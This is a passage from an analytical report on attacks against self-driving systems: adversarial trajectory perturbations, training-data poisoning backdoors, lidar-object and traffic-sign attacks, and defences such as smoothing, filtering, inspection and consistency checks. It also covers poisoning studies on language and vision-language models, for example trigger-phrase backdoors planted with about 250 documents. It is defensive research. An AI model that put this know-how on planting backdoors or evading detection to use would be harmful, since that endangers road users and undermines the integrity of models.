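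Adversarial training tackles the weakness in the model itself. At each step of training, the developer computes a path that misleads the current version of the model, then adjusts the model to forecast that path correctly. In symbols, the developer chooses the model's weights θ to solve:

minimise over θ the largest error that any allowed change δ can cause

Retraining a model on altered paths can make it worse at forecasting ordinary driving. In AdvDO, Cao and colleagues found that retraining reduced AgentFormer's average error under attack from 3.39 to 2.54 metres. On unaltered paths, however, the share of forecasts that missed the car's actual path rose from 28.2% to 35.1%. The retrained model's miss rate under attack was only slightly higher, at 36.4%.

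A second team led by the same researcher reduced this drawback. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) trace it partly to the randomness that prediction models use to generate several possible futures. This randomness interferes with the search for misleading paths, so the model trains on weak attacks. The team removed the randomness during that search, kept unaltered paths in the training data and added realistic artificial paths.

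When attacks altered paths by up to half a metre, retraining reduced AgentFormer's error from 5.09 to 2.73 metres (46%). It raised the error on unaltered paths from 1.86 to 1.91 metres (about 3%). Ordinary adversarial training reduced error under attack by only 25% and increased error on unaltered paths by 35%. In a test with a planner, the standard model had ten collisions under attack and the retrained model had none.

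The attack in these tests searched for longer than the attacks in training did. It also used the model's internals, so the defence didn't rely on keeping them secret. The test limited only how far each position could move, so some of the altered paths may not have been drivable. A real attacker has fewer paths to choose from, which makes the test harder than real driving in one respect. But the model trained against changes of a known size, and a real attacker doesn't have to stay within that size.

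Schumann and colleagues (2026) tested randomized smoothing, which needs no retraining. The system adds small random disturbances to the observed path, makes a forecast for each disturbed copy and averages the results:

g(X) = average of f(X + ε) over many random disturbances ε

A misleading path often works only because its details are exactly right, so disturbing it can weaken the attack, though results varied widely. On simulated left turns with changes of up to one metre, smoothing cut the average error of a model called ADAPT from 2.95 to 1.43 metres and left its error on unaltered paths almost unchanged. On the same turns, the best version of smoothing reduced Trajectron++'s error only from 2.06 to 2.02 metres.

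On recordings from German roundabouts, changes of up to 25 centimetres raised the error of Trajectron++ from 0.12 to 4.99 metres. Smoothing during both training and use cut the error under attack to 0.49 metres, but tripled the error without an attack to 0.38 metres. One poorly suited version of smoothing more than doubled the error under attack, to 10.6 metres. A developer would have to test smoothing on each model and type of road before relying on it.

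Schumann and colleagues define their attack on the prediction model without the averaging used in smoothing. The safest reading of these results is therefore that smoothing protects against an attacker who hasn't planned for it. An attacker who knew about it could look for a path that still misleads the model after averaging, which might reduce the benefit.

Smoothing can also support a certified bound, a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can push the output past a stated limit. The guarantee holds even against attackers who know about the defence, because it covers every such change, however the attacker found it. It usually holds only with high probability, because the system can try only a limited number of random disturbances.

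*TrajRS* (2026) gives a guarantee of this kind for pedestrian forecasts, certifying that a forecast stays within a chosen safety distance of the path the pedestrian actually takes. That path isn't known until the pedestrian has taken it, so the guarantee seems more useful for testing a model on recordings than for warning a car on the road. The method can work with any prediction model, but the guarantee would have to be recomputed for vehicles.

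*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) addresses a problem with models that forecast several different manoeuvres. If another driver may either turn or wait, averaging the two forecasts can produce a path that the driver would never take. The new method groups similar forecasts before smoothing them and provides certified bounds. On data from a driving simulator, its forecasts led to risky decisions, in which both vehicles chose to go, in 2.5% of cases, compared with 7.5% for plain averaging and 16.5% for another form of smoothing. These percentages compare the resulting decisions and are not guarantees against collisions.

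### One vehicle in one scene

The attacks in all four studies mislead one autonomous vehicle at a time. The attacker needs a car near the target and has to drive the altered path accurately, which Zhang and colleagues suggest would require software to control the attacker's car. The target's sensors also have to measure that path precisely enough to detect the small changes, which needs to be tested with real vehicles.

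The effect is also brief. If the 12 cars an hour in the earlier example each lost ten seconds to unnecessary braking instead of half an hour, an average of about 0.03 cars would be delayed at any moment, down from six. A collision could block traffic for much longer, but only on the street where it happened.

Zhang and colleagues found that the error under attack hardly changed when they removed half or all of the other traffic from their scenes. The error depended mostly on the path of the attacker's own car, so several robotaxis that run the same model and watch the same car might make the same mistake at the same time, although differences in their position and sensor readings could prevent this.

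An attacker would need cars near most of a fleet's vehicles at the same time to affect the whole fleet through altered motion. The pattern in UniAda works across scenes and needs no car nearby, but the attacker would have to insert it into each vehicle's camera images, which probably requires breaking into the vehicles' software.

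## Benchmark experiments that poison training data

Poisoned training data puts a backdoor in every car that uses the shared model before any car encounters the trigger, the pattern that activates the backdoor. An attacker who relies on deceptive motion has to mislead each car as it passes.

An attacker who poisons the training data doesn't have to find an error the model already makes, because they create the error and choose its trigger in advance. The flaw may also survive software updates, since each new version of the model can learn it again if the poisoned examples stay in the training data. But the cars won't fail together unless the trigger reaches many of them at once and no other check catches the error.

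### How a model learns a backdoor

During training, the developer adjusts the model's weights to reduce its average error over all the examples. If an attacker has poisoned a share ρ of them, training minimises:

(1 − ρ) × average error on clean examples + ρ × average error on poisoned examples

A poisoned example for a prediction model pairs the trigger with a false future, such as a car braking when it really drove on. If the trigger is rare in the clean examples, the model can learn to forecast normally in ordinary traffic and give the false forecast when the trigger appears. If it is common, the clean and poisoned examples contradict each other, and the model does worse on both.

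The mathematical limits in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) support this account. Poisoning a large share of the training data (a high ρ) harms performance on clean data, while poisoning a small share makes the backdoor unreliable. A trigger that differs more from the clean data interferes less with the model's normal behaviour.

Ordinary test scores don't reveal the backdoor because test scenes rarely contain the trigger. If 5 of 10,000 test scenes contain it and the forecast error is 10 metres larger in each, the average error over the whole test rises by only half a centimetre.

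The effect of poisoning is clearest in simple image classifiers. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), which used small pictures of digits and clothing, the backdoor worked in at least 96% of cases and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most 3.3 percentage points. Results are less clear for driving models, which have the harder task of forecasting a path.

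### Two studies of trajectory prediction

In *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023) assumed an attacker who can alter the training data but knows nothing about the victim's model. The attacker designs the poisoned scenes on a different model and hopes they also work on the victim's. Each scene pairs slightly unusual motion by a nearby vehicle with a false future path. The researchers also reshaped the mapped lanes so that the false path seems to follow the road and the scenes look natural to an inspector.

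The experiments poisoned 5% of the training scenes, about 1,600 in nuScenes and about 10,300 in Argoverse, a larger driving dataset. The table gives the average error in metres for five of the six models in the main test.

| Model | Dataset | Ordinary scenes, clean training | Ordinary scenes, poisoned training | Triggered scenes, poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGP | nuScenes | 0.94 | 1.06 | 2.67 |
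| HiVT | Argoverse | 0.66 | 0.75 | 3.67 |
| TNT | Argoverse | 0.95 | 1.14 | 3.61 |
| LaneGCN | Argoverse | 0.71 | 1.01 | 3.48 |
| MMTransformer | Argoverse | 0.70 | 1.49 | 3.05 |

Some of the error in the last column might occur in any model given such unusual motion. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful only if the poisoned model's error exceeded a clean model's error on the same scene by more than a metre. By that measure, the attack worked in 91% of triggered scenes on HiVT, the most accurate of the Argoverse models, and in 74% on PGP.

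How well the backdoor stayed hidden depended on the model. HiVT's error rose by less than half a metre in 95% of ordinary scenes. MMTransformer's average error on ordinary scenes more than doubled, which a developer who knew how well the model should perform would notice. But a developer whose data contained the poison from the start might have no clean version to compare against.

The attack still worked when the attacker could see only half of the training data. Its success rate on HiVT fell from 91% to 86%, although the share of ordinary scenes that HiVT handled normally fell more, from 95% to 83%.

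The results for larger shares of poisoned data are less reliable. The published success rates for 10%, 20% and 50% poisoning match, to two decimal places, those from a separate experiment that varied the number of attacking vehicles, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

The other main study, *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues, 2023), poisoned a model called Autobot, also on nuScenes. The attacker can change part of the data, including the recorded future trajectories, but has no control over training. Later, the attacker drives the trigger manoeuvre near the victim, and the model gives a false forecast for a third vehicle. The trigger worked even when the attacker's car was behind the third vehicle and should have had little influence on it.

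With 5% of the training data changed, the trigger raised the average distance between the forecast and the true path from 3.5 metres to 6.7 metres when the false response was braking, and to 4.6 metres when it was a curve. The error on ordinary scenes increased by less than a metre, though even half a metre might be noticed against a baseline of 3.5 metres.

Triggers that consisted only of another car's position failed because the model did not reliably distinguish them from ordinary traffic. With 10% of the training data changed, the model learned the false response poorly, and its error on ordinary scenes rose from 3.5 to 3.9 metres. Both results come from the contradiction between clean and poisoned examples that the formula predicts.

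Messaoud and colleagues also note that the standard score can fail to reveal a backdoor. Many models forecast several possible futures, and the score counts only the one closest to what actually happened. A backdoor that corrupts the other forecasts would not change the score on ordinary scenes, but a planner might still react to those forecasts.

Both teams started their tests at 5%, so the attacks might also work at lower percentages. Neither team connected its poisoned model to a planner, so the tests don't show how often the false forecasts would have caused dangerous driving.

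### Poisoning models that drive

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, measured driving directly. They used end-to-end agents that learned from recorded drives in a simulator, and the main agent also learned from scores for good driving. The agents received a structured description of the surrounding traffic instead of raw sensor data. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training data, and the trigger was the coordinated motion of other vehicles.

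On the easiest roads, the main agent completed every drive without the trigger and failed in 90% to 100% of drives with it. On the hardest roads, it failed in 56% to 100% of drives with the trigger and 21% to 33% without it, while a clean agent failed in 18%. The attack had much less effect on an agent that simply imitated the recorded driving, which failed on the hardest roads in 31% of drives with the trigger and 35% without it.

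The attacker controlled more than 10% of the data, because Chen and colleagues also added one harmless scene resembling the trigger for each poisoned scene, to teach the agent the difference. Without these harmless scenes, ordinary traffic that resembled the trigger made the agent fail in 78% to 100% of drives, and a developer would soon have found the problem.

*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacks a video world model, which predicts what the car's camera will see next. The attack trains the model to leave a particular kind of road user out of its predictions, which a separate module uses to plan the car's path. With 5% of the video sequences poisoned, the road user vanished from the prediction and the planned path continued unsafely in 86% of triggered cases, compared with 70% when 2.5% were poisoned and 12.5% for a clean model. Standard scores for video quality and planning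 on ordinary scenes did not get worse.

The planning module was trained only on clean data, but this did not protect it from a flaw in another part of the system. The backdoor was not very precise, because two sights that looked similar to the trigger set off the same failure in 25% and 31% of cases. This would give testers a better chance of finding it. Shuai and colleagues tested one open-source system and one trigger on recorded scenes. They did not simulate the driving that would follow, so they measured unsafe plans rather than collisions.

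Other researchers have poisoned models that interpret camera images. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an average attack success rate of 90% on a vision-language driving model with 2.5% of the data poisoned. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to make triggers that blend into the road scene. In *CIS-BA* (2025), an attack on an object detector worked better as the share of poisoned data grew to about 0.9%, then levelled off.

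Poisoning works better on some models than on others. *BadDet+* (2026) reports tests of earlier attacks on traffic-sign detectors. One attack, which makes the detector mislabel a sign, worked on only two of the detector designs, and only when more than half the data was poisoned. An attacker who doesn't know which design a company uses could therefore poison its data without effect.

### Whether the number or the share matters

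Poisoning 5 per cent of a research dataset is manageable. For a hypothetical company with 100 million training scenes, 5 per cent would be 5 million scenes, far more than an outsider could plausibly supply. But if an attack needs only a fixed number of poisoned scenes, whatever the size of the dataset, a large dataset gives much less protection.

The best evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of samples comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make every model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poison made up only 0.00016% of its training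 text.

An earlier paper, *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), reports a similar result for models that match images with text. The attack's success stayed almost constant across dataset sizes, except when only 75 of more than a million samples were poisoned.

Adding clean data can make data poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers kept 600 poisoned examples in a language model's fine-tuning data and added increasing numbers of clean ones. As the clean share grew, the unwanted behaviour became more common, then less common. With 20,000 clean examples, it appeared 77.3% of the time. Longer training was not the cause, because a model trained for just as long with only 100 poisoned examples showed the behaviour 7.7% of the time. The behaviour almost disappeared when the clean examples were general instructions.

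The share still affects how much the poison harms ordinary performance. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of a language model's training text without planting a backdoor. They found that the loss of ordinary performance follows an approximate power law:

relative loss of performance ≈ C × ρᵃ

Here C and a are constants fitted to the results, and both depend on model size and training length. In the simplest theoretical case, a equals 2, so poisoning a tenth as much of the data does a hundredth of the damage.

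These results suggest that a large dataset could make a backdoor harder to notice without making it much harder to plant. Applying the figure of 250 to cars would be premature, though, because the main driving studies varied the poisoned share within datasets of fixed size, which changes the number and share of poisoned examples together. A model may also need more examples to learn a manoeuvre than a phrase in a document, because a manoeuvre looks different at every speed and on every road, while a phrase is identical every time it appears.

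Some image backdoors also work reliably only above a minimum poisoning rate. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), several triggers that were weak at 1% poisoning became reliable at about 5%. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes a backdoor for models that control robot arms that needs only 1% poisoning, but it uses a trigger optimised beforehand to work with so little data.

### Who could insert the data

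In all these experiments, the attacker can already change the training data. Whether anyone could do so in practice depends on where the data comes from.

A company's own fleet logs are the hardest training data for an attacker to reach. An employee or an intruder could edit stored recordings, but anyone without access to them can only stage scenes on the street for the vehicles to record. Because the logs show what really happened next, that person would have to act out both the trigger and the false outcome with real vehicles, many times. Someone who staged 20 encounters a day would need 80 days to produce 1,600.

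Many of the poisons above can't be staged on a real road. A road user can't vanish from the street the way one does in the video attack by Shuai and colleagues, and driving past a robotaxi doesn't change the shape of the lanes in its map. If a company compared the lanes in each training scene with its own trusted map, it would probably remove the disguise that Pourkeshavarz and colleagues relied on. It could also check whether the camera, radar and lidar recordings agree, which would expose many edited videos.

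Waymo trains on better alternatives to what its cars did, and this relabelling should overwrite a false braking or steering command like the ones in the attack by Chen and colleagues. It would not change what another vehicle really did in a staged scene. When Waymo selects recordings for training, it might discard a staged encounter as unremarkable, or it might pick it out because the car handled it badly, which would make staged scenes a larger share of the training data than of the logs.

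Public datasets are easier to reach. Anyone can publish an altered copy, although a developer who downloads the original and checks its digital fingerprint will avoid it. Some datasets consist of links to web pages, and an attacker who buys expired domains can change the images behind those links. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a demonstration that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M this way, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. Driving datasets usually come as complete files, so this attack is more relevant to the general vision-language models that some driving systems build on.

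A developer who buys data also has to trust whoever labelled it. Chen and colleagues base their attacker on an outside annotation company. They note that the creators of nuScenes and PandaSet credit Scale AI with labelling and that BDD100K used Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. This makes false labels a realistic threat, but the attack also changed the car's own actions and added new scenes, which an annotator who marks vehicle positions could not normally do.

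A pretrained model can contain a backdoor even when the developer's own data is clean. Developers often fine-tune a published model and may have no access to its original training data. A digital signature can show that nobody replaced the file in transit, but not how the publisher trained the model. The video attack suggests that this risk is real, because the clean planning module inherited the world model's error.

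Crowd-sourced maps accept edits from strangers, so an attacker could alter lanes that later appear in training scenes, though reviewers or a comparison with recent sensor data might catch the change. Messaoud and colleagues suggest that a map feature, such as a type of crossing, could serve as a trigger, but they did not test this. A trigger in the map would threaten a fleet more than one on the road, because one map update could deliver it to every car in a city at about the same time.

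### Tracing and filtering the data

Provenance records show which vehicle or supplier produced each recording, who later changed it and when. Combined with digital fingerprints, they can reveal edits to stored data, but not a staged scene or a label that was false from the start. They may help most after a developer finds poisoned data, when the developer can remove everything from the same source and retrain the model. The two studies of trajectory prediction did not test provenance records.

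Outlier detection looks for examples that differ from the rest. Messaoud and colleagues counted how often the recorded paths left the road. In clean data, 5% of paths did. When the false response was a curve, the share rose to 9% with 10% of the data poisoned and to about 17% with 30% poisoned. When the false response was braking, the share stayed below 5%, because a braking car remains in its lane.

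Han and colleagues report that statistical filters on image datasets often discard a lot of clean data along with the poisoned data. This would be a problem for a driving company, whose rarest recordings may be the ones that train the model to handle unusual hazards.

Changes to the training process gave mixed results:

- Pourkeshavarz and colleagues limited the influence of examples that pulled the model's weights unusually hard, and added noise. Attack success on HiVT fell only from 91% to 89%.
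- Chen and colleagues tried a similar method, and their agents still failed in every triggered drive. Smoothing the recorded paths worked better when the backdoor caused sudden braking, reducing failures from 100% to between 21% and 31%. It prevented none when the backdoor caused a sudden turn.
- Messaoud and colleagues hid three quarters of the surrounding vehicles at random during training. This largely blocked the backdoor with 10% of the data poisoned but not with 30%.

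### Inspecting the data

Inspection works only if someone recognises the poisoned examples. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators examined images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisoned images that still had correct labels.

Messaoud and colleagues are more optimistic about driving data. They used software to group similar future paths and calculated how many scenes an inspector would need to view from each group. By viewing fewer than 200 scenes in total, the inspector would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one poisoned path. They assumed the inspector would recognise it as poisoned.

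However, grouping adds little at the poisoning rates they tested. If 5% of the scenes are poisoned, a random sample of 90 has a 99% chance of including at least one, since 0.95⁹⁰ is just under 0.01. An inspector who missed 86% of the poisoned scenes would need to view more than 650 to have the same chance of catching one. If an attacker needed only 250 poisoned scenes in a dataset of a million, even an inspector who missed none would have to view about 18,400 random scenes. Grouping could save much of that work, but only if it put the poisoned scenes together.

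### Retraining and scanning

A developer who suspects a backdoor can keep training the model on trusted data. Souly and colleagues found that this gradually weakened a backdoor in a language model, and that the speed depended on how they had introduced the poison. A backdoor may be harder to remove this way when less of the data was poisoned. In *BackdoorBench* (2024), fine-tuning changed an image model much less when 5% of its training data was poisoned than when 10% was.

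The trusted data must also be clean. Han and colleagues report that five defences that compare suspect data with a trusted set failed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned. Their own method uses a small set of verified examples, some clean and some poisoned. On a standard image dataset, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images that targeted a single picture, and discarded under 2% of the data. It also reduced backdoor attacks. The only other method that reduced them significantly further discarded so much data that the final model was wrong more than half the time. But Han and colleagues' method needs a few confirmed poisoned examples, and a driving company that has never detected an attack may have none.

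Backdoor scanning looks for signs of a hidden trigger in the data or the trained model. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) tested three standard defences, including one that scans the trained model, against an attack designed to evade them. The defences cut the attack's success rate on small images from 92–98% to 19–35%, which would still be unacceptable in a car.

Scanning can also happen while the model is running. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a defence that detects when part of an image draws an abnormal amount of the model's attention away from the text. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the defence recognised 97% of triggered inputs and cut the attack's success rate to nearly zero. Poisoning 0.1% of the data failed to implant the backdoor. A trajectory model has no text input, so developers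 would need a different way to detect triggers.

A car that detects a trigger also needs a safe way to keep driving. If it stopped, an attacker could still block traffic by setting off the detector.

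## Tests with physical objects and real vehicles

In a benchmark, researchers alter positions directly in the prediction model's input, but an attacker on a street can only change what the car's sensors detect. That change has to pass through perception, tracking and planning before it affects braking, and the error can disappear at any of these stages.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks against self-driving cars, ground robots and drones. They warn that fooling one component doesn't necessarily harm the vehicle as a whole. The survey has the same lead author as the 2022 lane-change study.

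### From the street to the brakes

An attacker has to prepare a physical object or pattern for the conditions they expect. Weather, lighting and passing traffic then change what the sensors record, and the object's apparent size and angle change as the car approaches.

A car's perception system also tracks objects over time, which corrects many isolated errors. If an attack hides an object in 90% of frames and the car's lidar takes ten frames a second, the car still detects the object about once a second, and the tracker can keep following it between detections.

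Many autonomous cars use sensor fusion, which combines data from several kinds of sensor. An object missing from the lidar data may still appear in the camera image. The survey covers 59 attacks on object detection or localization (the car's estimate of its own position), but researchers had tested only 4 of them against a system with sensor fusion.

The planner provides some protection too. A mistake about a distant vehicle usually won't change the plan, and a one-frame error may vanish before the car has slowed noticeably. But trajectory prediction can undo some of this protection by projecting a small error several seconds ahead. If perception gets a parked car's heading wrong, the forecast may show that car pulling out.

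Zhang, Luo and colleagues cover only systems with separate modules. Their findings may not hold for end-to-end models, which can lack a separate tracker.

### A parked car that seems to pull out

In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) put ordinary objects near a parked car. The objects distort the car's shape in the lidar data, so the perception system gets the car's position and heading wrong. The prediction model then forecasts that the parked car will drive into the autonomous car's path, and the planner makes the autonomous car brake, accelerate or change lane to avoid it. The researchers mention causing traffic jams as one possible motive.

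The attacker has white-box access to the perception and prediction models but can't see the victim's live sensor data. The attack targets the moment the victim reaches a chosen point on the road, because the prediction models depend most on the latest observation.

Lou and colleagues report a collision rate of up to 63%, meaning the share of forecasts in which the parked car's false path crossed the autonomous car's planned path. No cars actually collided, because the tests used 100 recorded scenes from nuScenes with the objects added by computer. To reach 63%, the attacker must be able to run up to 2,000 trials on the victim's software. With 100 trials, the rate was 40%. When they built the attack on Trajectron++ and tested it on AgentFormer, the rate was at most 31%.

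In the physical test, a car with a lidar and a precise satellite receiver drove past a parked car at about 5 or 10 km/h. A trial counted as a success if the planned path moved by more than a metre on average.

| Condition | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Objects where the attack required them | 18 of 20 |
| Objects at random positions | 0 of 10 |
| Objects moved 30 cm from the required positions | 1 of 5 |
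| Car a metre to one side of its expected line | 5 of 10 |

These results show that real objects and a real lidar can produce a false forecast that changes the plan. The car only recorded data, which the researchers then fed to the driving software, so the results don't show a car braking by itself. The speeds were also far below those of normal city traffic.

The software relied on lidar alone to detect other vehicles. Waymo's cars also use cameras and radar, and a camera image might have shown that the parked car's heading hadn't changed. Lou and colleagues leave attacks on several sensors to future work.

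The effect may also be brief. Once the car passes the chosen point, the false observation becomes one of several older ones and influences the forecast less, so a car that braked there might resume normal driving almost at once.

### Making the error last

Yu, Han and colleagues (2025) tried to overcome this limit in *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*. They also placed objects near a parked car, but chose the positions to mislead the prediction model at several consecutive moments. They compared the two attacks on 50 recorded scenes from nuScenes, using roughly the same definition of a collision, an overlap between the two cars' future positions.

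| Attack | Three steps before the main moment | Two steps before | One step before | Main moment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lou and colleagues | 26% | 10% | 24% | 42% | 26% |
| Yu and colleagues | 38% | 58% | 52% | 64% | 53% |

The newer attack lasts longer, but its duration is long only by the standards of a prediction model. If the steps match nuScenes' labelled frames, which are half a second apart, all four moments fall within 1.5 seconds.

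The exact percentages are less certain because each scene counts for two percentage points, and the result at the main moment ranged from 44% to 68% depending on how thoroughly the computer searched for object positions. A more thorough search didn't always produce a better result. On a prediction model the attacker hadn't used, the new attack had a collision rate of 26%, slightly below the older attack's 28%, although it brought the forecast path closer to the victim's on average.

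Yu and colleagues also report that the older attack stopped working if the victim car was only 10 cm from the expected point. This seems to understate the older attack, which still succeeded in half of the physical trials when the car was a metre off its line, although the two teams measured success differently. Yu and colleagues' own attack weakened only slightly with errors of up to a metre. These results come from recordings, so the longer effect still needs to be tested with a real lidar.

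### Production cars and traffic signs

Physical tests of other parts of the driving system are often small as well, partly for safety. *Beyond Crash* (2026) used a model car in two indoor settings to test an attack that steers a vehicle towards a destination the attacker chooses. For *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), researchers drove a test vehicle on closed roads in an industrial park, with a team member ready to stop it by remote control. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports tests on ground vehicles in which false laser signals shifted the position estimates of three localization programs by more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a lane.

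Commercial cars are harder to attack because their makers don't publish the software. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. Later success on a single vehicle model revealed little about how common the weakness was.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four production cars from popular American-market brands. They reproduced three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, which use stickers to stop a car from recognising a stop sign or speed limit sign. They built each attack on two public models and tried it on every car that could read the targeted sign, for a total of 30 combinations with three runs each.

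| Attack | Success on unfamiliar academic models, in the original paper | Successful combinations on production cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| Average or total | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The attack with the best academic score failed on every car, although its inventors had reported success on one commercial vehicle. RP2 had the worst academic score but worked in all three runs of one combination. Both successes involved the same car and the stop sign. No attack hid a speed limit sign from any car.

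Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate is generous because it counts all the cars sold by five brands, while the team tested only one model from each of four. The tests show only whether the dashboard displayed the sign, and they involved driver-assistance systems, not robotaxis.

### Why the production cars resisted

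Wang and colleagues found what they call spatial memorization in three of the four cars. Once one of these cars detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until it has driven past. The researchers showed these cars a sign for one second and then hid it, and the cars still had it stored a minute later. An ordinary tracker typically drops an object less than three seconds after it disappears.

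An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car must succeed during the whole approach. Suppose the approach has n stretches, each long enough for the car to recognise and remember the sign, and the attack hides the sign in stretch i with probability fᵢ. If the stretches are independent:

chance of hiding the sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

If an attack must succeed in all five stretches of the approach and has a 50% chance in each, it works only about 3% of the time. The usual academic measure, which averages the success rate over the approach, would give 50%.

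Wang and colleagues used the new measure to retest the attacks on academic models at ordinary road speeds. The average success rate on models the attacker hadn't used fell from 39.1% to 12.6%, much closer to the result on production cars. Even with white-box access, RP2's success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6%. Much of the apparent gap between academic and production systems may therefore come from how researchers score an attack.

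Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The one car without it also resisted every attack, and the car that failed twice had it. The attackers' public models may have differed too much from most of the commercial ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vulnerable car might use an older design, because carmakers are slow to adopt new models, or that its maker tuned it to avoid false alarms. They couldn't check either idea without access to the software.

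The slow test speed probably also helped the cars. The tests took place in a rooftop car park with a 5 mph limit. At that speed, a car needs about 22 seconds to cover the 50-metre approach, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph. The slower car has many more chances to recognise the sign, so the researchers' formula suggests the attacks might work more often at road speed.

Memory has the opposite effect when an attacker wants the car to detect a sign that doesn't exist, because a single success is enough:

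chance of a false sign = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₙ)

With the same five stretches and a 50% chance in each, this attack works about 97% of the time. On academic models that the attacker hadn't used, SIB's version of this attack scored 64.2% on the new measure, compared with 12.4% for its hiding attack. The tests on production cars covered only hiding, so they provide little evidence about attacks that make a car stop without reason. A robotaxi could check an unexpected stop sign against its detailed map, but it still has to obey temporary signs put up by road crews.

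### One object and many passing cars

In each of the 30 sign tests, the attack either fooled the car in all three runs or failed in all three. Three of the four cars resisted every attack. Similarly, Lou and colleagues' attack succeeded in 18 of 20 passes with the same car and software. These samples are small, but they suggest that an object which fools one robotaxi will probably fool others with the same software and sensors, while a car from another company may pass safely.

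But cars in a fleet don't all follow exactly the same line. With 12 passes an hour, as in the earlier example, a 50% success rate for cars a metre off the expected line would mean six false forecasts an hour. As with misleading motion, brief braking by each car wouldn't block the street.

A car that stopped completely could be a bigger problem, because its sensors might keep picking up the same misleading view. Researchers can't test this by replaying recordings, because the software's decisions don't change what the recording shows next. They would have to let the software control a real car on a closed road.

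A fixed object is also easier to deal with than a flaw in an update. If cars repeat a mistake in one place, as in the two accidental collisions in Phoenix, the operator can route other cars around that place while someone inspects it. Moving the objects by 30 cm usually stopped the attack by Lou and colleagues, and driving the parked car away would presumably stop it too.

The objects' positions also depend on the scene, so an attacker would have to work them out again at each site. Stickers on traffic signs might be easier to reuse, but the sign tests suggest a design that works on one company's cars will often fail on another's.

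### Checks between sensors and over time

According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, benchmark results show that sensor fusion makes attacks on a single sensor harder. It doesn't guarantee safety, since one team made a physical object that both camera and lidar failed to detect, and another altered only the lidar data but made it outweigh the camera evidence. Too few attacks have been tested against fusion to know how much it protects a commercial fleet.

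Some lidar makers vary the timing of their laser pulses or give them a recognisable pattern, so the sensor can reject false signals. This should help against laser attacks like the one in *SLAMSpoof*, but not against objects near a parked car, because those reflect the sensor's own pulses.

Consistency checks look for observations that don't fit together. Lou and colleagues designed one around the parked car's heading, which their attack sometimes reversed from one frame to the next. A real car can't turn faster than its speed and steering allow:

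largest possible change in heading = v × Δt × tan(θ) / L

Here v is the car's speed, Δt is the time between frames, θ is the largest steering angle and L is the distance between the axles. A parked car has a speed of zero, so its heading shouldn't change. When the check finds at least two impossible changes, the system replaces the suspicious observations with physically plausible ones, so the autonomous car can keep driving.

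The check caught 178 of 400 attacked scenes. The researchers compared it with two existing defences, again counting forecasts that crossed the autonomous car's planned path:

| Defence | Collision rate under attack | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | None |
| Heading check | 25% | Little extra computing |
| Adversarial training | 35% | Final error on ordinary scenes rises from 2.18 to 2.22 metres |
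| Randomly varied perception, run five times | 18% | Much more computing during driving |

All 400 scenes contained an attack, so the test doesn't show how often the heading check would make wrong corrections in ordinary traffic. The check may also do worse against the newer attack. Yu and colleagues report that the false forecasts their attack produces change smoothly over time, which could make them harder to filter out, but they would need to test the heading check directly to know.

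PercepGuard, an existing defence, detected only 4 of the 400 attacks. It flags objects whose movement doesn't match their label, such as a "person" who moves like a car. It probably missed the other attacks because the parked car still had the correct label and the errors in its position were small.

Vehicles can also check their observations against each other's. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe systems that use agreement between vehicles to reject false data, provided that the vehicles can communicate reliably and trust each other's reports. Two robotaxis in a fleet could view the same parked car from different angles, and an object that misled one might not mislead the other. But both would interpret the scene with the same model, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between cars with different software.

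## Fleet-wide failures observed on public roads

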